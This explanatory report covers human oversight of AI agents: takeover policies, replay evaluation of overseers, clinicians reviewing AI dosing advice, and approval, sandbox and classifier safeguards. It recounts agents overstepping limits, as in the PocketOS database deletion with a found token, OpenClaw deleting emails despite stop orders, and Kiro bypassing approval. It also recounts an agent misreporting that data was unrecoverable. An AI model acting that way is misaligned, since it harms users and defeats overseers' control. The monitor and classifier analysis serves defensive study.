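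Clustering also doesn't prove that one error causes the next, because a difficult task can produce several errors independently. An early error is a reason to watch more closely in either case, but if the errors come from the task's difficulty, correcting the first one won't prevent the later ones.

### Learning when to take over and hand back

Yan and colleagues then trained a policy to switch control between a person and an agent, using only a simulator. The policy sets how urgently to switch and, while the person is in control, how much effort to put into checking. It tracks past incidents with counters that go up after each incident and fade at different speeds. The score rewards project quality and penalizes human work, handovers and instability.

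| Average score (higher is better) | Agent starts in control | Person starts in control |
|---|---|---|
| Near-optimal policy with full information | −93.3 | −94.2 |
| Learned switching with incident memory | −93.6 | −94.7 |
| Learned switching without memory | −95.0 | −97.2 |
| Agent always in control | −98.1 | n/a |
| Person always in control | n/a | −96.0 |

The policy without memory still had access to the number of past incidents, but not their timing. If the person started in control, this policy did worse than never handing over control. Memory did not help with two other learning algorithms, so its benefit depends partly on the training method.

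In one example run, the learned policy became more likely to take over after incidents. During quiet periods under human control, it checked less and became more likely to hand back control. When the agent started in control, the person was in control 0.9 percent of the time if each incident had half the standard effect on later ones, 46 percent at the standard effect, and 74 percent at one and a half times the standard.

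Who starts in control matters more when the penalty for handovers is higher, because the policy then tends to keep whoever is already in control. When the penalty per switch rose from half to twice the standard amount, the share of time under human control rose from 58 to 82 percent if the person started, but fell slightly, from 45 to 43 percent, if the agent started.

The simulator assumes that incidents trigger further incidents and that checking weakens this effect, so its results can't confirm either assumption. The recorded runs support only the idea that past incidents help predict new ones. They don't show whether a takeover would have helped.

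### Replaying a run with and without the intervention

Judging whether an intervention helped requires knowing how the run would have ended without it. In *ReplayRCA*, Canale and Soulis (2026) estimate this in a simulated back office for an online shop, where agents issue refunds, cancel orders, send emails and correct stock records. They restore the exact state before a chosen step, then have the same agent finish the task five times after the overseer's action and five times after its own original action. The effect of the intervention is the difference between the two success rates.

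The second set of replays is necessary because agents sometimes recover by themselves. When Canale and Soulis replayed the original action from random steps of failed runs, the agent succeeded 28 percent of the time. Without this comparison, an overseer would get credit for those recoveries.

In the live test, five AI models acted as overseers on 87 recorded runs, of which 62 had failed and 25 had succeeded. The overseer saw each irreversible action before it happened and could replace one action per run. Nobody told it how the run would end.

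| Overseer | Change in success rate on failing runs | Failing runs interrupted | Successful runs interrupted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | +45.5 points | 59 of 62 | 2 of 25 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | +43.5 points | 62 of 62 | 3 of 25 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | +35.5 points | 61 of 62 | 1 of 25 |
| GPT-6 Luna | +32.9 points | 62 of 62 | 8 of 25 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | +30.6 points | 62 of 62 | 3 of 25 |

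A single well-chosen action can thus rescue many failing runs. But explaining a failure afterwards is a different skill from preventing it. When GPT-6.1 Sol saw the complete failed runs and knew that they had failed, its corrections raised the success rate by 45.2 points, compared with 30.6 points when it intervened live. Its live interventions came earlier than the other models' did, and 81 percent of its interventions made the agent read something, such as a document or an order, after which the agent could still make the same mistake.

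Failures were also far more common in this test than they would be in most workplaces. If only one run in 100 were going to fail, an overseer that interrupts 12 percent of successful runs, as DeepSeek V4.1 Flash did, would raise about 12 false alarms for each failing run. Canale and Soulis subtract 5 points per interruption, so 12 false alarms and one correct interruption would lose about 65 points and gain about 44, if the false alarms had no other effect.

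### What a handover costs

A person who takes over in the middle of a task has to work out what the agent has done and why it stopped. *Designing for Doubt* recommends that the agent block its next action, name what is missing (which may be information, confirmation that an earlier step worked, or permission), and record the problem and how it was resolved. The agent then asks a specific question, makes one limited check, or hands control to a person. In a preliminary test with 144 scenarios, software that enforced such pauses blocked 87.5 to 91 percent of hazardous actions and kept 75 to 92 percent of authorised tasks usable. These figures don't measure how well a person can continue the work.

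Joshi and colleagues suggest telling the clinician why the agent is uncertain. If the agent has seen too few similar patients, more data would help. If similar patients respond very differently to the same treatment, only careful treatment can reduce the uncertainty.

Delay matters most when one error makes others more likely. In the earlier example, where an agent's error rate jumps from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10 after its first error, the agent makes about 37 errors in 1,000 decisions if left alone. If a person takes control 10 decisions after each first error and returns the agent to familiar conditions, the total falls to about 2. With a delay of 100 decisions, the total is about 10. The simulator in Yan and colleagues' study reports every incident immediately, so it leaves out the time needed to notice a mistake.

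Waiting times also depend on how many agents share a reviewer. Suppose one clinician oversees 20 dosing agents that each make one decision an hour, and an answer takes 10 minutes on average. In a standard queueing model, where questions arrive at random and the time to answer varies, the average wait is

10 minutes × ρ / (1 − ρ)

where ρ is the share of the clinician's time that the questions take up. If the agents ask about 10 percent of their decisions, the average wait is 5 minutes. At 25 percent it is 50 minutes, and at 30 percent the clinician has no spare time and the queue keeps growing. The sequential deferral rule uses a fixed cost per question, so it ignores the way each question delays the others. Its designers could let the cost rise with the length of the queue.

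Help can also make a good result worse. In Kiyani and colleagues' medical test, extra clinical information corrected 10.6 percent of Qwen's diagnoses, yet overall accuracy fell from 37.4 to 36.9 percent, so the information must have turned about 11 percent of the diagnoses from right to wrong. The missed-support rate doesn't include this harm, so an agent that asks more often could lower its rate even as its results get worse.

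Canale and Soulis examined corrections that models proposed after a failure. In one case, the agent had issued the refunds correctly but sent an incomplete email. One model changed the amount of a refund instead of correcting the email. With this change, the agent failed in all five replays, although it had succeeded in three of five with its original action.

A software team can look for such harm by replaying runs on a copy of its system, but a hospital would need a simulator it trusts or a trial that compares patients treated with and without the interventions.

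## How people handle machine advice, and how to present it

An agent that only advises depends on a person to notice its severe errors. The rule for choosing between acting and advising assumed a reviewer with an invented catch rate of 0.95 and a false rejection rate of 0.05. Researchers have since measured both rates for intensive-care doctors, who did worse on both, even though the conditions probably made errors easier to spot than they would be at work.

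### Unsafe doses in a simulated ward

Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025), in *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, tested 38 doctors in a mock ward with a mannequin, a working monitor, a paper chart and a nurse played by a researcher. (Festor also led the earlier work on penalties for the AI Clinician.) Each doctor saw six patients with sepsis, which made 228 trials. Each trial had four steps:

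1. The doctor examined the patient and chose doses of fluid and a vasopressor for the next hour.
2. A screen showed an AI recommendation, with explanations.
3. The doctor chose the doses again and could ask for a senior colleague's opinion.
4. The doctor said whether they would stop the recommended dose if a machine were about to give it automatically.

The researchers wrote the recommendations themselves, so they knew which ones were dangerous. Each doctor got four safe recommendations and two unsafe ones, which were extreme overdoses or underdoses. One unsafe recommendation was a large increase in vasopressors for a patient whose blood pressure was already high and whose heart valves were infected and leaking.

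| Doctor's response | Unsafe recommendations | Safe recommendations |
|---|---|---|
| Would stop it (95 percent interval) | 83% (75 to 91) | 29% (21 to 37) |
| Asked for a senior opinion | 57% | 36% |

If requests for senior help also count as catches, doctors caught 92 percent of the unsafe recommendations. Counting them is reasonable only where a senior doctor is available and makes the right decision. Junior doctors asked for a second opinion in 70 percent of cases, compared with 28 percent for senior doctors.

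In one of the two unsafe cases, the nurse then tried up to three times, following a script, to change the doctor's mind. Two of the 38 doctors, both junior, gave in and allowed the unsafe dose.

The nineteen doctors with working eye-trackers looked at the AI's screen 37 percent more when the recommendation was unsafe, but they didn't spend more time on its explanations or look back more at the chart and monitor. They may have recognised the dose as extreme, in which case a subtler error would be harder to catch.

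Rejecting a recommendation doesn't cancel its influence either. Festor and colleagues measured the pull of the advice as

(final dose − first dose) / (recommended dose − first dose)

A doctor who first chooses 0.2, sees a recommendation of 0.6 and settles on 0.3 has moved a quarter of the way towards the advice. This fraction did not differ significantly between safe and unsafe advice. Because unsafe recommendations were further from the doctors' first choices, vasopressor doses shifted by an average of 0.08 micrograms per kilogram per minute after unsafe advice and 0.01 after safe advice. A doctor can therefore refuse an overdose and still give more of the drug than they first planned. The review inequality leaves out this harm because it counts every error the reviewer stops as harmless.

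### The review inequality with measured rates

Review pays when the harm it prevents is greater than its cost plus the gains it loses to false rejections. For the dosing agent, the measured rates give

harm prevented: 0.83 × 0.0001 × 5,000 = 0.415 units per decision

gains lost: 0.29 × 0.9999 × 1 ≈ 0.290 units per decision

Review is now worthwhile only if its burden is less than about 0.125 units per decision, compared with 0.425 for the invented reviewer. This limit is also imprecise, ranging from almost zero if both rates are at the unfavourable ends of their intervals to about 0.245 if both are at the favourable ends.

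At 0.1 units per review, the reviewer raises the average return only slightly, from 500 to about 525 units per episode, but reduces the share of episodes with a severe error from 9.5 to 1.7 percent. A hospital that looked only at the average return would see little reason to employ the reviewer.

The false rejection rate probably overstates the loss, because a doctor who rejects a safe dose may choose another that is just as good. The doctors chose widely different doses for the same patient even before they saw any advice. If the doctor's own dose recovers half the gain, review is worthwhile up to about 0.27 units.

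Senior opinions also take time. They raise the catch rate from 0.83 to 0.92, which prevents another 0.045 units of harm per decision. But doctors asked for help after 36 percent of safe recommendations. For this benefit alone to justify consulting a senior, the time each consultation takes would have to do less than 0.045 / 0.36, or 0.125, units of harm. Seniors could also help by approving safe doses that a junior would have stopped.

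### How suspicious a reviewer should be

A reviewer who stops more proposals can catch more errors, but will also stop more good proposals. Signal detection theory, a standard model of such judgments, distinguishes how well a reviewer can tell good proposals from bad ones and how readily the reviewer stops a proposal. It assumes that each proposal gives the reviewer an impression of danger, which is stronger on average for bad proposals but varies from case to case. The reviewer stops any proposal whose impression of danger is above some level.

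If the impressions follow two normal distributions of equal width, the measured rates determine the distance between them. The other rows of the table show how the same doctors would perform if they were more or less suspicious.

| Reviewer | Catch rate | False rejection rate | Highest cost at which review pays | Episodes with a severe error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More suspicious | 0.95 | 0.55 | never pays | 0.5% |
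| As measured | 0.83 | 0.29 | 0.125 | 1.7% |
| Less suspicious | 0.62 | 0.11 | 0.20 | 3.7% |

The less suspicious reviewer produces the highest average return but lets through more than twice as many severe errors as the measured one. If the hospital allowed severe errors in at most 1 percent of episodes, it would need the more suspicious reviewer, and the average return would be about 325 units at 0.1 units per review. The cautious policy described earlier does better without any review, averaging about 395 units with a severe error in 0.1 percent of episodes.

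Training doctors to be more wary therefore has limited value. They would catch more errors, but they would also reject more good advice unless they became better at telling good advice from bad, for example because they had more time or another measurement.

### Why catch rates at work may be lower

A third of the recommendations in the simulation were unsafe, so each doctor saw two in under an hour. A clinician who reviews 20 dosing agents, each making one decision an hour, would see a severe error about once every 62 eight-hour shifts.

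People often miss things they rarely see. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner asked volunteers to look for a tool in cluttered pictures. The volunteers missed about 7 percent of the tools when half the pictures contained one, but about 30 percent when only 1 percent did. Spotting a tool is a different task from judging a dose, so these figures don't carry over directly. Still, the dosing agent's errors are a hundred times rarer than the tools were when 1 percent of pictures contained one.

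When people expect few errors, they may also reject good advice less often, as in the last row of the table. The review would then look more efficient because it would stop fewer good proposals, but severe errors would reach patients more often.

The unsafe doses were also extreme, and Festor and colleagues acknowledge that this could have inflated the catch rate. The doctors had no time pressure and took about seven minutes per patient, while the clinician with 20 agents has at most three minutes per decision, even if they have no other work. The researchers had also told the doctors that nobody had tested the AI on current patients, which may have made the doctors more careful than they would be after months of good recommendations.

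Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a machine's output instead of checking for oneself. It can lead people to follow a wrong recommendation, or to overlook a problem because the machine raised no alarm. *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2023) cites an experiment in which only 10 percent of 50 general practitioners disagreed with wrong AI advice about a skin problem. It also cites an experiment on reading X-rays, in which specialists rejected poor advice much more often than non-specialists but still didn't catch all of it.

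For the dosing agent, a catch rate of 10 percent would prevent only 0.05 units of harm per decision. Review would then do more harm than good if the doctor rejected more than 5 percent of good proposals. At the measured false rejection rate of 29 percent, the doctor has to catch at least 58 percent of severe errors for review to be worthwhile, even if the review itself adds no burden. If the review adds a burden equal to 0.1 units of harm, the minimum rises to 78 percent. The measured catch rate is 83 percent, which leaves little room for a decline.

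There is little evidence that explanations help here, although they are a common remedy. Nagendran and colleagues asked 86 intensive-care doctors to prescribe for patients described on a computer. Depending on the case, a doctor saw no advice, the doses other doctors had chosen, an AI recommendation alone, or an AI recommendation with a list of the measurements that had influenced it most.

| Advice shown | Average change in fluid (ml per hour) | Average change in vasopressor (micrograms per kg per minute) |
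|---|---|---|
| Other doctors' doses | 70 (not significant) | 0.04 (not significant) |
| AI recommendation | 90 | 0.05 |
| AI recommendation with explanation | 85 | 0.05 |

The explanations made no substantial difference to the doses. Doctors who rated the explanations as useful did not follow the explained advice more closely, so a hospital can't use a satisfaction survey to tell whether explanations affect prescribing. However, the explanations were very simple, and the study measured only how far doses moved, not whether doctors caught errors.

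### Good advice that looks strange

Some treatments that improve on current practice will look wrong to the doctor reviewing them. Festor and colleagues call this the "mysterious oracle dilemma". If the doctor rejects everything unfamiliar, the agent can't improve on current practice.

Suppose the dosing agent's severe errors all look strange to the reviewer, but some of its good proposals do too. A reviewer who rejects every strange proposal catches all the errors. If 1 percent of proposals look strange, this loses about 0.01 units of gain per decision and prevents 0.5 units of harm. But if more than half of proposals look strange, the lost gain exceeds the prevented harm. Rejecting strange advice is therefore sensible when an agent seldom departs from normal practice, but it defeats the purpose of an agent that developers built to do so.

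Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues (2025) trained an agent of the second kind in *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock* (OVISS). Patients in septic shock usually get norepinephrine first, and doctors can add a second vasopressor, vasopressin. The agent learned when to add it from the hourly records of 3,608 patients at five California hospitals. The researchers compared its rule with the treatment that 10,217 patients elsewhere received.

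| | Clinicians | Learned rule |
|---|---|---|
| Patients given vasopressin | 31% | 87% |
| Median time after the start of shock | 5 hours | 4 hours |
| Median norepinephrine dose at that point (micrograms per kg per minute) | 0.37 | 0.20 |

The rule would have given vasopressin to at least 56 percent of patients who never received it. Patients whose hourly treatment agreed with the rule had 19 percent lower odds of dying in hospital, after adjustment for how ill they were (odds ratio 0.81, 95 percent interval 0.73 to 0.91). A doctor who rejected the advice as too aggressive might therefore have seemed to be causing deaths.

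The result was less stable than that interval suggests. When Kalimouttou and colleagues lowered the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.95, the odds ratio rose to 0.91 and its interval included 1, which means no effect. The association was also no longer significant when they used two-hour steps or weighted the parts of the reward differently. They calculated that an unmeasured factor could explain the whole effect if it raised both the risk of death and the likelihood of following the rule by just over 45 percent.

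The Bottom Line's *OVISS*, a review on a website that appraises intensive-care studies, points out that the learning method could choose, without penalty, actions that doctors had never taken in a given state. Offline agents tend to overestimate the value of such actions. The review also questions the reward, which gave 1 point for each hour survived and deducted 20 for death. On those terms alone, a patient who dies after 44 hours scores the same as one who leaves intensive care alive after 24.

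Other readers were cautious too. *ABC'S of AI*, a guide for clinicians who read AI studies, calls the mortality benefit larger than expected, because earlier randomised trials had found little or no clear effect on deaths. In the CHEST Physician article *Study shows earlier vasopressin initiation for sepsis reduced in-hospital mortality*, the critical-care doctor Natalie Achamallah said that OVISS did not show that reinforcement learning makes these decisions better than clinicians do.

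### What a randomised trial found

A trial registered as NCT06217562 has since tested earlier vasopressin directly. According to *Protocol and Statistical Analysis Plan for the Vasopressin for Septic Shock Pragmatic (VASSPR) Cluster-Crossover Randomized Trial*, 13 hospitals in Utah and Idaho alternated between two recommended thresholds for adding vasopressin. The thresholds were doses of other vasopressors equivalent to 0.1 and 0.4 micrograms of norepinephrine per kilogram per minute.

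The trial included 3,959 adults and found no significant difference in survival or recovery over 28 days, as Europa Press reported in *Administrar antes un medicamento para el choque séptico no mejora la supervivencia* (2026). Cardiogenic shock, in which the heart can't pump enough blood, was slightly more common with early treatment. Deutsches Ärzteblatt, in *Septischer Schock* (2026), also reports that starting earlier did not improve mortality or other outcomes.

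The trial did not test the learned rule, which also considers lactate, organ failure and the time since shock began, and could in principle select the patients who benefit. Doctors in the trial could also depart from the recommendation, which would shrink any difference between the groups. But clinicians in OVISS typically started vasopressin near the trial's higher threshold, while the rule typically started it at about half that dose. If earlier treatment were the main reason for the lower death rate in the records, a trial of nearly 4,000 patients should have shown some sign of a benefit. Confounding now looks like a more likely explanation for the lower death rate.

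On this evidence, accepting or rejecting early vasopressin in 2025 would have made no difference, but a doctor could not have known that from a single patient. When an agent differs from normal practice in most cases, a hospital should run a trial to find out whether the agent's approach is better, before reviewers have to decide that one patient at a time. Reviewers can then concentrate on proposals that are unusual even for the agent.

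### Why people and machines together often do worse than the better of the two

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pools the results of 106 experiments. On average, people with AI did better than people alone, but worse than the better of the person or the AI working alone. The losses were concentrated in decision-making tasks, while tasks that involved creating something tended to show gains. Combining the two also tended to help when the person was better than the AI and to hurt when the AI was better.

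This pattern makes sense if people are poor at knowing when to overrule a machine. Someone who is usually wrong when they disagree with the AI makes the result worse by intervening. The doctors who were measured do something similar when they overrule the dosing agent, stopping about 3,500 good proposals for every severe error they catch.

But these experiments mostly measure average performance. For the dosing agent, a reviewer can prevent more than four in five severe errors while leaving the average almost unchanged. So where severe errors are possible, evidence that a person and a machine perform worse together on average is not enough to reject human review. It does justify looking for a way to present advice that doesn't depend on the person knowing when to overrule it.

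### A narrowed set of choices

In *Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions*, Straitouri, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025) let the agent rule out some actions and the person choose from the rest. They tested this with 1,600 people, who each played ten rounds of a game about a forest fire. Players try to save as much as possible of a forest laid out as a grid of 100 tiles. At each step, they put out one burning tile, while fire may spread from the others to neighbouring tiles.

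The system works as follows:

1. A deep Q-network estimates the value of putting out each burning tile and rescales these values so that the best is 1 and the worst is 0.
2. The system keeps the best tile and every other tile whose value is within ε of it. A small random boost to the other tiles makes the cut-off less abrupt.
3. The player has to choose one of the tiles that remain.

The value of ε controls which burning tiles players can choose, from almost none except the agent's top-ranked tile at 0 to all of them at 1. Players did best when ε was about 0.1, earning 29.65 percent more reward than players without help and 2.31 percent more than the agent alone.

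The gain over the agent is small but statistically significant, and it goes against the usual pattern in the meta-analysis. A likely reason is that players could no longer overrule the agent when it estimated a large difference between actions. They could choose only when its estimates were close, and their own judgment may have helped in those cases.

The right value of ε depends on both the agent and the people, so developers have to find it by experiment. Straitouri and colleagues designed an algorithm that tries values across the whole range, discards those that do clearly worse and searches more finely among the rest. The search can take thousands of games, which is practical online but not with patients, so a hospital would have to run it in a simulator with real doctors or accept a rough value.

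A narrowed set can also prevent the reviewer from correcting the agent when it is confidently wrong. Suppose the dosing agent badly overestimates the value of a dangerous dose, so that its rescaled value is 1 and the next best dose has 0.8. With ε at 0.1, the clinician can choose only the dangerous dose, so the catch rate for that error is zero, however alert the clinician is. Straitouri and colleagues measured only average reward, and they say high-stakes uses would need further work on safety.

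One remedy would be to keep "leave the dose alone" and "call a senior doctor" in every set. Developers could also apply a shield first, so that the agent's estimates rank only actions that passed an independent check. The narrowed set would then also protect patients from some of the clinician's mistakes, because it would exclude doses that both the shield and the agent reject.

### Tips, warnings and single recommendations

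General tips are meant to improve a person's habits while leaving each decision to them. In *Improving human sequential decision making with reinforcement learning* (Bastani, Bastani and Sinchaisri, 2025), an algorithm compared people's choices with a good policy and turned the most useful difference into a short rule. Players managing a virtual kitchen did better with these tips and combined them with their own strategies. A doctor can check a tip before using it, but a wrong tip could affect every patient the doctor treats, so a hospital should review it as carefully as it would a guideline.

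An agent that only gives warnings can raise false alarms or miss dangers, but it never proposes a wrong dose. The system that looks for dead ends in sepsis treatment is meant to be used this way. Warnings can still do harm. Festor and colleagues mention an alert for acute kidney injury that performed well on past records but worsened outcomes in use. Doctors may also assume a dose is safe because the agent gave no warning, when the agent may have failed to detect the danger.

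A single recommendation is the easiest form to act on, but the best decision for an agent that controls every step may be bad advice for someone who follows only some of them. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet (2024) study this problem in *The best decisions are not the best advice*. For example, suppose a plan to raise a dose now and lower it in an hour gains 10 units if the doctor follows both steps, but loses 10 if the doctor follows only the first. A simpler treatment always gains 5. In the simulated ward, doctors let 71 percent of safe recommendations through. If they followed the second step at that rate, the plan would be worth

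0.71 × 10 − 0.29 × 10 = 4.2 units

The agent should recommend the simpler treatment unless doctors follow the second step at least 75 percent of the time. Developers therefore can't work out which advice is best until they know how often people follow it.

### Asking for the person's judgment first

In the simulated ward, doctors committed to a dose before they saw the AI's recommendation. They still changed their prescription in 46 percent of trials, so advice can influence doctors even after they have made a first judgment. Festor and colleagues had no comparison group that saw the advice first, so their study can't show whether deciding first helps doctors catch more of the AI's bad advice.

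The clearest advantage of having the clinician and the agent each choose a dose is that it records their disagreements. A hospital could let a proposal go ahead when the two doses are close and call a second doctor when they are far apart. If the agent makes a severe error once in 10,000 decisions and the clinician once in 50,000, and their errors are independent, both will be wrong together once in 500 million decisions.

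Real errors are unlikely to be that independent, because the agent learned from doctors' records and it and the clinician may lack the same fact about a patient. The clinician also has to work out every dose, so the agent saves no time and may add some. The method therefore takes too much time for routine hourly adjustments, but it could suit the small share of decisions in which a severe error is most likely.

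## Approval, blocking and undo in software agents

A clinician who oversees 20 dosing agents has at most three minutes for each decision. A software agent can propose a new action every few seconds, so a person who must approve each one has even less time. Unlike a patient's kidneys, however, files and databases can be copied in advance and restored if an agent damages them.

Two incidents from 2026 illustrate these facts. In each, the agent made a bad choice, a permission let it carry that choice out, and the usual means of recovery was missing or inaccessible.

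### The PocketOS database

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use to manage bookings, payments and vehicles. On Friday 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted the company's production database, the live one that customers depended on. About 30 hours later, the founder, Jer Crane, described what happened in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*.

The agent was part of Cursor, a code editor, and ran on Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. It was doing a routine task in staging, a separate copy of the system for testing, when it hit a mismatch in login credentials. Although nobody had asked it to delete anything, it chose to fix the problem by deleting a volume, the unit of storage that holds a database at Railway, PocketOS's hosting company. It searched for a token (a code that authorises commands), found one in an unrelated file and used it to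 send Railway a single command, which deleted the volume in nine seconds.

When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. Crane calls this a confession, but a model's later explanation is weak evidence of why it acted. The guess is at least plausible, since the volume had the same name in staging and production, according to *How to manage AI agents without wrecking your business* (Aquino, 2026), an article based partly on an interview with Crane.

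PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web domains, but it also let its holder delete volumes. Crane writes that Railway's tokens can't be limited by operation, environment or resource. Railway's Mahmoud Abdelwahab partly disputes this in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. Narrower tokens existed, some for a single environment of a single project, but Railway's set-up process didn't make the right choice obvious. PocketOS's token had the widest access possible. The narrower tokens mostly limit where a command works rather than what it does, so a token for managing domains in production might still have been able to delete the production database.

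Railway carried out the command without asking for confirmation. A person who deleted the same volume from Railway's dashboard would have had 48 hours to undo it, but deletions made through Railway's programming interface (API) took effect immediately. PocketOS's backups were in the same volume, so they were deleted too. The newest copy Crane could restore was three months old. On Saturday morning, people arrived to collect rental cars, and the companies had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping to reconstruct them from payment records, calendars and emails.

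Railway also kept disaster backups elsewhere. *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) reports that Railway had restored the data, apparently in full, by 27 April. Its customer had still lost a weekend. Railway now applies the same 48-hour delay to deletions through the API as to those from the dashboard.

### The deleted email

In February 2026, Summer Yue, a director of alignment at Meta, connected the open-source agent OpenClaw to her email. She asked it to suggest what it would archive or delete and added "don't action until I tell you to", but it began deleting emails anyway.

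The programmer Simon Willison (2026) reposted Yue's account with a screenshot of the conversation. The agent was running commands to put everything older than 15 February in the trash, except messages on a list to keep. At 6:00 pm Yue asked what it was doing, and over the next three minutes she told it three times to stop, but it carried on. She couldn't stop it from her phone, so she ran to the computer that hosted it and, according to the AI Incident Database (2026), terminated it there.

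Accounts of the damage vary. The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission* reports that the agent trashed and archived hundreds of emails. In Ahmed (2026), *The world's largest tech gathering is talking about 'accountability laundering'*, the researcher Kate Crawford describes the loss of an entire inbox. None of these accounts reports whether Yue recovered the messages. She may have, since mail services usually keep trashed messages for a while.

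Yue's explanation is that the agent lost her instruction to wait when her large inbox triggered compaction. In this step, agent software replaces a long history with a shorter version, because a language model can take in only a limited amount of text at once. A leftover instruction to "be proactive" may also have contributed. According to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*, Yue had deleted all such instructions she could find but thought she might have missed one.

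The agent only needed to read messages to suggest which ones to delete, but it also had permission to move them. The only safeguard was Yue's instruction, which was just more text in the model's input. If the software had blocked deletion until Yue approved a list, losing the instruction would have done no harm.

The arrangement had worked for weeks on a small test inbox, but that was poor evidence that it would work on her real inbox, because the small one had never triggered compaction.

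### What the incidents say about causes and frequency

No public evidence links either deletion to reinforcement learning. Developers train these models in several stages, and nobody has published a comparison showing which stage, if any, made the deletions more likely. In Yue's case, the lost instruction may be enough to explain the deletion.

The PocketOS deletion fits two categories in Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, a 2026 account of a safeguard for its coding agent. One is overeager behaviour, in which the agent tries to help but goes beyond what the user would approve. The other is an honest mistake about how much an action will affect. Training that rewards finished tasks could encourage overeager behaviour, but this is still a guess.

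Similar incidents happened before and since. In July 2025, Replit's agent deleted a customer's database and told him that he couldn't restore it, but he restored it himself (Fortune, 2025). Antipov (2026), in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»* ("The database is destroyed. I am to blame"), described a July 2026 incident in which an agent destroyed a production database that it had mistaken for a test one, and backups saved only part of the data. Two months later, Fadilpašić (2026) reported in *'I broke something'* that a Claude Code agent had deleted 48,000 files in just over 100 seconds. These reports show that newer models still make such mistakes, but not how often, because nobody has counted the sessions in which nothing went wrong.

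*When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a larger collection with the same limitation, helps to explain why the damage varies. It sorts 695 publicly documented incidents into 12 kinds of failure, all of which occurred at both low and high autonomy. What people could see, stop or undo depended on how an organisation had set up the agent as well as on the model. In one case, Amazon's Kiro agent was supposed to fix a bug but took a cloud service in mainland China offline for about 13 hours. It had an engineer's elevated access and acted without the two-person approval required for production changes.

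### Approving every action

The most obvious safeguard is to have a person approve each action. By default, Claude Code requires approval before running a command or changing a file. Anthropic reports that users accept 93 percent of these approval requests and warns of approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review*, by Gomes and McPeak of Cursor, describes the same problem.

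The 93 percent figure doesn't by itself show that people approve carelessly. If only 10 of 10,000 actions were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9 percent. Measuring fatigue would require knowing what share of dangerous actions reviewers block and how that share changes over a long session. Neither company reports that share. Approval fatigue is still a reasonable worry, since people often miss things they rarely see.

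It also matters whether the approval rule is in the agent's instructions or in the system that carries out its commands. Yue's rule was an instruction to the agent. Crane's project also had written rules against destructive commands, and he concludes that such rules are only advisory. He wants the system that carries out a destructive command to require a confirmation that no agent can complete, for example by text message or email.

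One of Crane's suggestions is to make a person type a volume's name before an agent can delete it. This would have been a weak check in his case, because the staging and production volumes had the same name, but he would at least have learned that the agent was about to delete something.

### Safe lists and isolation

A safe list names the actions an agent may take without asking. In Claude Code's auto mode, these include reading and searching files. The agent can also edit files inside the project, because version control stores earlier versions and lets a person review the edits later. Users can add their own rules, but auto mode suspends very broad ones, such as permission to run any command.

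This works for actions that are safe in every situation, but many actions are not. Gomes and McPeak give the example of a command that runs a script, which may be harmless or dangerous depending on the script's contents. Deleting a volume can likewise be routine in staging and disastrous in production.

Toolmakers can also remove a dangerous action. *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database* (Madden, 2026) describes a new version of the database tool Prisma that no longer has a reset command. This is a shield in the sense used earlier, but it prevents only mistakes the agent would make with Prisma.

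Isolation puts the agent in a sandbox, a closed environment from which it can't reach other systems. Anthropic describes sandboxes as safe but laborious, because someone has to configure each new capability and any task that needs the network breaks the isolation. PocketOS had only partial isolation, because the agent's task was in staging but the agent could reach a token that worked in production.

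An agent's permissions therefore matter more than what its environment is called. A team can give the agent a separate token for each task, limited to the access that task needs, and store all other tokens elsewhere. This takes effort before anything has gone wrong. At Railway, the token that was easiest to create also had the most access.

### A second model that judges each action

Some actions are too varied for a list and too frequent for a person. Auto mode sends these to a second model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, which acts as a classifier and decides whether to allow or block each action before it runs. The classifier sees the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's own explanations. It works as follows:

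1. A quick first pass answers yes or no, with instructions to block when in doubt.
2. If the first pass blocks an action, the classifier looks again, this time with written reasoning, and may allow it.
3. If the block stands, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way to continue.
4. After three blocks in a row or 20 in total, the system stops the agent and asks a person.

The classifier treats anything the agent chose for itself as unauthorised until the user says otherwise. For example, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches" (old lines of development in a code project), and the agent prepared to delete the shared copies on a remote server. The classifier should block the deletion, because the user may have meant only the copies on their own machine.

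Anthropic tested the classifier on three sets of actions:

| | First pass only | Both passes |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary actions wrongly blocked (10,000 by employees' agents) | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Real overeager actions missed (52) | 6.6% | 17% |
| Artificial attempts to send data outside missed (1,000) | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The 17 percent in the middle row is the most informative figure but also the least precise. With 52 cases, the 95 percent interval is roughly 9 to 30 percent. The true rate could also be worse than the measured one, because the 52 actions come from sessions where an employee refused the action or someone flagged it later, which leaves out anything nobody noticed, and because Anthropic used the same set to tune the first pass.

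Suppose 10 of an agent's next 10,000 actions are dangerous. With both passes, the expected numbers are

needless blocks: 9,990 × 0.004 ≈ 40

dangerous actions missed: 10 × 0.17 = 1.7

Only about 8 of the 48 blocks would be justified. If the misses are independent, the chance that at least one dangerous action gets through is about 84 percent. (Errors may cluster, as the recorded agent runs suggested, and then the chance would be different.)

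The first pass alone would block about 850 ordinary actions and miss 0.7 dangerous ones. Adding the second pass avoids about 810 of those needless blocks but misses one more dangerous action. This is worthwhile if a miss does less than about 780 times as much harm as a needless block. A needless block usually means one retry. If a retry takes a minute, 780 of them take 13 hours, and PocketOS and its customers together probably lost more than that. A team could reasonably use the strict first pass alone for commands that affect production and both passes for everything else.

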